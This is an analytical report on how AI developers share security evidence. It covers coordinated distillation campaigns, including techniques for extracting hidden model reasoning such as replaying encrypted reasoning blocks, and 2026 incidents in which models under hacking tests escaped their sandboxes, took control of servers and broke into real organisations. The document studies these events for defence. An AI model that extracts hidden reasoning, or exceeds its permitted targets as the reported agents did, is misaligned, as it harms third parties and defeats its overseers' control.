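An alliance of over 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft calls for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, joint analysis, and prompt notification of any affected organisation. The Forum's public documents contain no comparable promise to notify victims. The exchange might also publish detection rules for other companies to run on their own systems. Its governance is meant to keep any single vendor from controlling the findings.

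The exchange focuses mainly on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves and sometimes gain access they should not have. A company might learn through the exchange that such an agent had entered its systems. It is uncertain whether the exchange would also handle a human spy in a developer's network, because the organisers were still asking for ideas in August.

Governments may hold evidence that no developer can find in its logs, such as an informant's report that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen model. Proposals for closer contact with intelligence agencies are therefore relevant to weight theft, even when they focus on other threats. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and developers would combine what they know. She is mainly worried that people will use AI to make biological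 weapons, and she points out that knowledge of how hostile actors try to acquire dangerous AI capabilities is highly classified. Stealing model weights is one way to acquire such capabilities.

Hersman lists similar proposals from three think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with frontier developers, and the Center for a New American Security wants more sharing with the industry generally. She also warns that trust is low. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models over the company's objections, then let it restore them at the end of the month. A developer may hesitate to tell an agency about a theft if it thinks the agency might respond by shutting down its product.

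Designating AI as critical infrastructure could go furthest, because it would cover weights explicitly and might bring in outside monitoring. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation that proposes this, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation, which 16 US sectors already have, can give companies incident-response help, tailored threat intelligence in real time, and access to federal security systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, often free of charge. If AI developers let CISA monitor their networks, it could compare evidence across companies, as it did across federal agencies in the Salt Typhoon case. However, developers might refuse monitoring of the machines that hold the weights.

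A former Homeland Security official told Johnson that trying to choose a lead agency would start a turf war, as the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken on larger roles in AI. CISA may already be losing ground to other agencies. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the new task force have left CISA out, and that experts think the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without it.

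## How AI developers compared evidence of model copying

Several of the Forum's members compare evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is the closest frontier developers are known to have come to cross-victim correlation. The same few companies appear to be copying from several developers at once, but each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models.

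Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures.

### How a campaign looks from inside one company

A distiller needs a very large number of answers from the model it is copying. The most useful material is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Developers usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing the full text.

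Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get around this through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

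A single account in such a network can look ordinary. The campaigns Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Investigators therefore look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt would not be suspicious from one customer, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some groups of accounts also shared payment methods or sent their requests at coordinated times.

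Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises other checks that US agencies recommend, such as looking for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details. An honest company's automated software might also do the first two, so these signs are more convincing when many accounts show them together.

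### The disclosures of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying from Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer use and image analysis | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
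| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

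Anthropic says it was highly confident about all three companies, partly because "in some cases" industry partners had observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It does not name these partners or say which campaigns they had seen. All the evidence it cites for individual companies comes from its own records or public information. The partners may therefore have confirmed what Anthropic already suspected, instead of revealing a campaign it had missed. Anthropic also says it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

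Google had published its own findings eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, but names none of them.

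On the same day, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and was using new methods to hide it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The suspicion dated back to 2024, when security researchers at another company, Microsoft, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface for programmers, according to Just Security.

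### What the companies exchanged and what came of it

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect these campaigns. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a fuller copy of the same report, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

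The developers could compare several kinds of trace. Prompts are promising because a company that copies from three models may well send all three the same questions, though it can easily have a model reword each question. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, as it was with the networks of hijacked routers, because it may show only that both developers have found the same reseller.

OpenAI gave the clearest account of a finding that it shared. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes attempts, beginning in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, an average of less than four each, which is far too few to make a typical user stand out. OpenAI then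 searched for related prompts, found a group of more than 15,000 users, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether one actor was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI shared its findings with the FMF and government channels, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that used their services.

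One of the methods exploited the way OpenAI stores hidden reasoning. OpenAI sends it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had used a very similar method on Claude, and that it had also passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day.

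Two developers had found similar methods and suspected people connected to the same company. It is not publicly known whether either developer's warning helped the other find its campaign. The method alone would be weak evidence of a common attacker, because independent researchers had also found a way to do this. They tested it on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported the flaw to the providers. Each company could then fix the flaw without comparing records with the others.

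That month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described a wider campaign, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six companies copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would see enough to detect the campaign. They advise model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to several models to compare what they see. xAI, which owns Grok, is not a member of the FMF, so the Forum cannot carry out this comparison alone.

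The agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A ban at one developer could therefore cause a sudden increase in traffic at another. If the first developer tells the others when it closed the accounts and what the prompts looked like, they can search for similar prompts from that time onward.

The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, so a developer that searched only those months could miss some of the evidence.

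Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported better defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal test in which automated attacks recovered earlier hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time, but from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2%. These are the companies' own measurements, and the improvements they describe come from changes to their own services, so it remains largely unclear whether exchanging evidence helped.

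The campaigns continue, and OpenAI still acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

### The replies and the accusers' commercial interest

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. When Anthropic accused Z.AI in October, Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Reuters report in The Straits Times). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China's government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

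The accusers have a lot to gain from calling this use of their models an attack. Most Chinese developers let anyone download and run their models, which makes the models cheaper to use and threatens the American companies' sales. According to the Hindustan Times, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic presented distillation to the US government as a national security threat, and that officials then threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for keeping restrictions on advanced chip sales to China.

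Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that Google was assessing threats to its own products in its report, and calls Google's description of such cloning as theft "somewhat loaded". American companies have also copied from each other. The US advisory names xAI only as a victim, but Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* recalls OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk had admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

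The developers reply that a copied model may help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse. OpenAI's evidence on one part of this argument is mixed. It trained two versions of a model on a stronger model's work, one with the exact hidden reasoning and the other with only what a customer would see. The version trained on the hidden reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit how much dangerous ability a copy acquires.

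Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue from these networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Its motives could still be commercial, since a company may gain more by slowing a competitor than it loses in sales.

The objection is a good reason for caution about the word "attack", the estimates of harm and the policies the companies want. It does less to undermine the evidence of coordinated accounts, whose use would break the companies' terms whatever it was called. But outsiders cannot check the attributions without the underlying records, and the joint advisory adds little independent support if the agencies relied on the same records.

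### Copied outputs and stolen weights

Distillation and weight theft both help a competitor catch up, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats distillation and industrial espionage as separate routes. A distiller needs only the access a customer has. OpenAI stressed that the operators in its July case had not broken its encryption or entered a database. Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the same distinction and says it saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks.

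Evidence of distillation is also much easier to find than evidence of weight theft, because a distiller has to keep sending requests through the developer's own service. If a developer had only a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing each suspicious request, it would still detect about 15 in a campaign the size of DeepSeek's. A thief may need to copy the weights only once, and with the same odds would almost certainly go unnoticed. The distiller also has to return when the developer releases a better model, as MiniMax did within a day.

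A developer risks little by sharing evidence about customers. A suspicious prompt or payment card reveals hardly anything about its internal systems, and the other developers want to stop the same companies. Reporting a campaign can be slightly embarrassing. OpenAI had to admit that a flaw made it possible to recover hidden reasoning, but it could announce the repair at the same time. Evidence of stolen weights would come from internal systems and expose a failure to protect them. Banning an account would not repair the damage, because the thief would already have the model. The exchange over distillation therefore shows that these competitors can share evidence when doing so suits all of them, but it gives much less reason to think that one of them would report a theft of its weights.

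Developers could still use the exchange to look for intruders. When a competitor reports the addresses of a network that resells access to models, the recipient could search for them in its employees' logins as well as its customers' records. Many innocent customers may connect through a reseller, but an engineer would have hardly any reason to. The search would take only minutes, though finding no matches would be little evidence that there was no intruder.

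## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

Developers measure how well a new model can hack by having it attack simulated networks, usually with some of its normal safeguards switched off. In 2026 several models got out of such tests and broke into real organisations. One contractor, Irregular, ran many of the tests. Because the intrusions came from the developers' own tests, they or their contractors had detailed records of what the models had done, which victims of spying almost never have. Even so, most of the developers found out only after somebody else had reported a similar case.

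| Made public | Developer and victims | What prompted the search | Records searched | Whether the victims already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI, Hugging Face | An alert on OpenAI's own network | Files the models had stored in an outside account | Yes, but not who was responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic, three organisations | OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts of 141,006 test runs | Two did not, and Anthropic had not reached the third |
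| 4 August | OpenAI, one website | A notice from Irregular | Irregular's logs | Unclear |
| 5 August | Meta, one company | Probably a notice from Irregular | Unclear | Unclear |
| 18 September | Google, three companies | A notice from Irregular | Probably Irregular's logs | Unclear |

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their findings

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and data. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal data and several credentials. The company detected the intrusion itself, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model, and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. It had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was involved. The disclosure gave no server names or accounts that another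 company could have searched for.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network on 19 July. Staff traced it to a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the AI agents had stored in an account at another company, and called Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

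Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. This suggested a possible connection, though two different intruders might have found the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, which together with the credentials left little doubt of a connection. The companies matched their evidence within a day of starting to compare it. OpenAI announced the result on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

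Hugging Face's public disclosure probably contributed less to this than the dates suggest, because the alert came from OpenAI's own network and OpenAI would presumably have called about the credentials anyway. If Hugging Face had published the server's name on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it four days earlier.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June the same kind of monitoring alert led staff to the test, and they decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. A hacking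 test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may be why staff did not take the first alert more seriously.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement had a clearer effect on Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after the announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

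After OpenAI's case, Anthropic knew to check whether any model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It had no address or file hash to search for, but did not need one because its transcripts record what a model wrote and did at each step. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of them for about three months.

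On 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, although in the most serious incident a model had accessed a company's database and several hundred rows of its data. These victims might never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic had not searched for them. In another incident, a model published a malicious program in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic checks removed the program after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell the registry's staff where it had come from, and sent them indicators.

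Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey. The July review either missed this incident or did not cover it, unless it happened later.

### Irregular as a hub

All three of Anthropic's July incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company whose clients also include OpenAI and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI's earlier announcement had prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to a second OpenAI incident, all within eight days.

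Meta followed on 5 August, saying that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (statement quoted in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Irregular had also warned Google by the end of July. All four developers therefore knew about their cases within roughly a week of Anthropic's discovery, although one said nothing publicly for another seven weeks.

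Irregular could work this quickly because most of the cases came from one test. Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack and had not noticed that a real website used the same name. The test machines were also connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several developers then attacked the same real site. Once one client pointed out the problem, Irregular knew which test to examine in the others' logs, much as SolarWinds' customers knew which Orion update to look for.

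The shared target also makes the victims hard to count. The developers' figures for tests run by Irregular add up to eight (three each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from OpenAI and Meta), but the number of separate organisations is probably lower.

Irregular had the logs but had not noticed the break-ins. It says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test. This makes break-ins hard to detect, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success. In a test that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their permitted targets. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Watching how much data left the test was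 apparently more useful than trying to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

Irregular was much less open with the public than with its clients. In early August it would not tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month, it wrote in a post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that all the affected clients had been named. Further down, the post mentions only "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, as PwC did its clients in Operation Cloud Hopper, but it could have left Google's name out without implying that the post covered every affected client.

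Irregular also gave no total number of incidents in the post, arguing that the cases were not materially separate because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. He is clearly right when the aim is to find victims, since each affected organisation has to examine its own systems. Irregular did call for a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as transcripts, and the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange might provide one.

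### Google's silence and the role of the press

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May by guessing passwords or using login details it found online. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal uncovered them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google had decided not to announce them because the model did no damage, and that Google compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner.

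The comparison is weak, because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look for vulnerabilities. But Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities, although it is unclear when, so the victims did not need the press to learn of the break-ins. Everyone else depended more on the press. By August, three developers had acknowledged break-ins during Irregular's tests, and without the Journal's questions the public would probably still think there were only three such developers.

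Outsiders also exposed two of OpenAI's incidents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, describes how independent researchers searched the internet in late August for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers, using it as a message board. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. Others said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one.

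The other case involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Its operators knew at once that something was wrong. On 11 May new accounts began uploading hundreds of files, and RubyGems had to stop accepting registrations for four days, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI konfirmon se agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale shkaktuan ndërprerje*, an Albanian version of an Anadolu report. Researchers publicly attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents on 11 September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the service but described their tasks as benign. RubyGems had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had records of the attackers, but four months passed before the two were publicly connected.

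Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) report that on 16 September OpenAI announced six more cases and a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

### The delay in the Medicare case

OpenAI took longer to tell the Australian government about an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not report it until 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

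Most of that time had passed before OpenAI knew. It then waited at least ten days and perhaps as many as 40. A developer may need some of this time to confirm what its model did and find the right person to tell, but the victim's logs can expire in the meantime. If a system keeps its logs for 60 days, the entries for 18 June disappear on about 17 August. A warning in the first days of August would have reached the victim in time to save them, but one on 10 September would have been too late. Even with 90 days of logs, a victim warned on 10 September would have had less than a week to save the entries. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional notice with the date and the system involved, and asked the government to preserve its logs while the investigation continued.

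### What would be different with a spy

These incidents show that AI developers can act quickly on each other's disclosures. Twenty days after Hugging Face's first post, three developers had publicly acknowledged break-ins by their models. But these break-ins were much easier to find than a foreign intelligence service would be.

Anthropic could read what its models had done, and often their written reasoning, because it had run them. A developer looking for a spy has only its own logs, because the equivalent records of the spy's work are on the spy's own machines or on rented servers like those that US investigators copied in the Salt Typhoon case.

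The agents also made little effort to stop their victims from linking the evidence each held. They passed credentials to each other, used one outside account for several days and left Hugging Face with the name of an OpenAI server. A spy as careful as the BRICKSTORM intruders would probably not leave the same server name at two developers.

Anthropic's method is more promising than matching individual traces, because it needed only a description of what had gone wrong elsewhere. Developers could use the same method to search their records of who had read their weights, if they kept those records long enough. Anthropic still had its transcripts from April when it searched in July, but a developer that kept its access logs for only 30 days would have lost its April logs by then.

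OpenAI's missed alerts are a worse sign. Its agents took administrator control of an internal server, crashed it and carried on for two more weeks before the company understood what was happening. A spy would be far quieter, although most spies would lack the agents' advantage that staff expected them to be on the network and to attack things. A spy who got into the same test environment could try to pass for a model under test. The transcripts would help staff detect this, because no recorded run would account for the spy's commands.

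A contractor such as Irregular could also attract spies, because it works with several developers' unreleased models. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its clients' systems. If a spy did reach those clients through Irregular, its records could show which of them to warn, as HPE's records did in Operation Cloud Hopper. But Irregular found the 2026 break-ins only after a client told it where to look, and a spy's victims may have nothing to report.

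## What keeps a handful of competitors from speaking openly

A developer that finds a spy in its network has to decide whether to tell its competitors. It can leave its name off the report, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is so small that this does little to hide the developer's identity.

### Anonymity among six companies

The FMF has six members, so a member that receives an anonymous report knows the sender is one of the other five. If the report mentions a kind of chip that only two of those five use, the recipient can guess the sender correctly half the time. In an ISAC with 5,000 members, a detail that fits one member in a hundred still leaves about 50 candidates.

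Vaguer clues also help identify a report's author. Suppose one of the five companies is four times as likely as each of the others to describe its machines in a certain way. A recipient who reads that description should put the chance that this company wrote the report at 4 in 8, or 50%. Recipients can also combine clues from different reports. If a report in March fits only companies A and B, and one in June with the same style fits only B and C, then B probably wrote both.

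Even the replies can expose the sender. If three of the five companies tell the whole group they have searched their logs and found nothing, suspicion falls on the other two. The sender can avoid this by replying as if it had just received the report, but then it has to deceive the companies whose help it wants.

A cautious sender will therefore remove details, including some that would have helped the others search. If recipients know what kind of machine an intruder used, for example, they know which logs to open first. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish anonymous reports from confidential ones, where somebody knows who the reporter is but keeps the name from others. Confidential reporting lets that person vouch for the report and ask the sender questions, but in a group of five competitors, the others can still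 try to guess who sent it.

### What the sender risks and who benefits

A competitor that guesses who sent a report could hint at the breach to customers. The FMF's agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security, but a victim would have trouble proving that a salesperson's remark came from its report. Customers might ask whether the thief had also read their data, and an insurer might raise the victim's premium or dispute a claim. Investors may also react. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a study which found that some breaches significantly reduced a company's market value.

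Most of the benefit goes to the recipients, who can search for the intruder without admitting anything. The sender gains if a recipient finds a match and replies with new traces. In the invented example, firm B did this, and firm A then discovered a second infected machine. But the sender takes the risk before it knows whether anyone will search or answer.

### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon and colleagues work out what two firms would do if each could benefit from the other's security work. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ on security and would lose *L*₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends *x*₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns. The chance of a breach at firm 1, *P*, falls as either *x*₁ or θ₂*x*₂ rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise

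*P*(*x*₁, θ₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁,

which is its expected loss plus its spending. Firm 2 does the same.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $100 million if it were alone, and each can share either half of what it learns or nothing. Their formula then gives these results:

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
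|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Each spends $67 million | Firm 1 spends $100 million, firm 2 spends $50 million |
| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends $50 million, firm 2 spends $100 million | Each spends $100 million |

Both firms are equally secure in all four cases, so only the cost differs. If firm 2 shares, firm 1 saves $17 million by withholding its own findings. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 spends $100 million whatever it does. Firm 1 therefore never gains by sharing, and neither does firm 2. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without extra incentives both will share nothing, although both would pay less if someone could make them share.

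In other versions of the model, sharing also changes how secure the firms are. One would usually expect it to make them more secure, but in one of the paper's examples a firm cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose.

One obstacle in this model is probably smaller for AI developers. In the model, sharing hurts firm 1 only because firm 2 then spends less on security and has less to offer in return. A developer that receives an attacker's address from a competitor is very unlikely to cut its security budget. The two firms in the model also choose only once, whereas six companies that deal with one another for years can stop helping a member they catch withholding evidence.

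The model also leaves out some obstacles that matter more. It omits embarrassment and assumes that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues made that assumption deliberately, to show that sharing can fail even between firms that wish each other no harm. A developer might well win customers from a competitor that had lost its weights. But it would also face whoever now had a copy of a leading model, which gives it some reason to want such thefts found and stopped.

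Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by bringing in customers. In their model, two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security (*t*) and what fraction of their security information to share (*s*), and then set their prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

*t*₁ − *kt*₂ + *dt*₂*s*₂ − *g*(*s*₁, *s*₂).

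Customers like firm 1's investment, and *k* measures the extent to which firm 2's investment draws them away. They trust firm 1 more when firm 2 shares what it knows with firm 1, and *d* measures this effect. The last term, *g*, is the business firm 1 loses if information about its breaches leaks.

Under these assumptions, both firms share some information, but never all of it. When firm 1 shares, firm 2's product becomes more attractive and firm 2 can charge more for it, so firm 1 is under less pressure to cut its price. The effect is strongest when customers can easily switch between the products. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that large firms share more than small ones, and that both firms share more if one commits first. Frontier developers should be good candidates for sharing by this reasoning, because their products are close substitutes.

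But the result depends on the assumption that a firm can begin sharing at little cost. In the paper's example of *g*, the cost grows with the square of what the firm shares. If the other firm shares nothing, sharing a tenth of one's information costs only a hundredth as much as sharing all of it. A developer that reports a theft to five competitors cannot begin with so little exposure. A single address from its logs may reveal that someone in the group has had an intruder, and one or two further details may reveal who.

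Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share nothing if one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product. News of stolen weights could have this effect by making customers doubt every developer's security. Their economic model fits the exchange of evidence about distillation better, because a developer loses very little by sharing a suspicious prompt.

Both models concern firms that want to prevent breaches, and neither includes the chance that one firm's evidence reveals an old breach at another. This matters for the remedy that Gordon and colleagues propose. Each firm would pay the sharing body an amount equal to the other firm's actual losses. In return, it would receive a fixed sum equal to the losses the other firm should expect if both shared everything and spent the right amount on security. Suppose firm 2 would lose $100 million in a breach and would have a 2% chance of one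 even then. Firm 1 would receive $2 million, and would pay $100 million if firm 2 suffered a breach.

This would make firm 1 care about firm 2's losses as much as its own, but it would backfire with thefts that nobody has noticed. Firm 1 pays only for breaches that are discovered, so if it found a trace that might reveal an old theft at firm 2, sharing that trace could cost firm 1 $100 million.

Gordon and colleagues' best evidence on actual behaviour was a 2002 survey. About 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. These results are consistent with their model, but fear of embarrassment would explain them equally well.

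### The 2015 law and its short extensions

The 2015 information-sharing law removes part of the legal risk. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or each other. The protection covers only the sharing, so customers could still sue a developer for failing to prevent the theft.

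Congress has repeatedly let this protection run out or come close to it. The law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, as Federal News Network reports. Congress then extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk. (EconoTimes had given mid-November.)

A longer extension of the sharing law has wide support, but it is unclear how it would pass. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, a vote to begin considering the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader there, objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost, so the result doesn't indicate what senators think of the sharing law. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked separate long-term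 bills. He wants any extension to forbid the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

In early December, negotiators were discussing temporary government funding until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Earlier funding measures have extended the sharing law, and this one might too. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, so Paul will probably lose his chairmanship then. Maggie Hassan, a senior Democrat on his committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension of the law.

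The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Daniel, of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That could affect the AI developers more than the Alliance's members, because the FMF is still trying to bring in other companies.

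A newcomer's lawyers would want to know what protects a report the newcomer sends during a lapse. One Senate bill would have protected such reports retroactively, which suggests that its sponsors did not think existing law clearly protected them.

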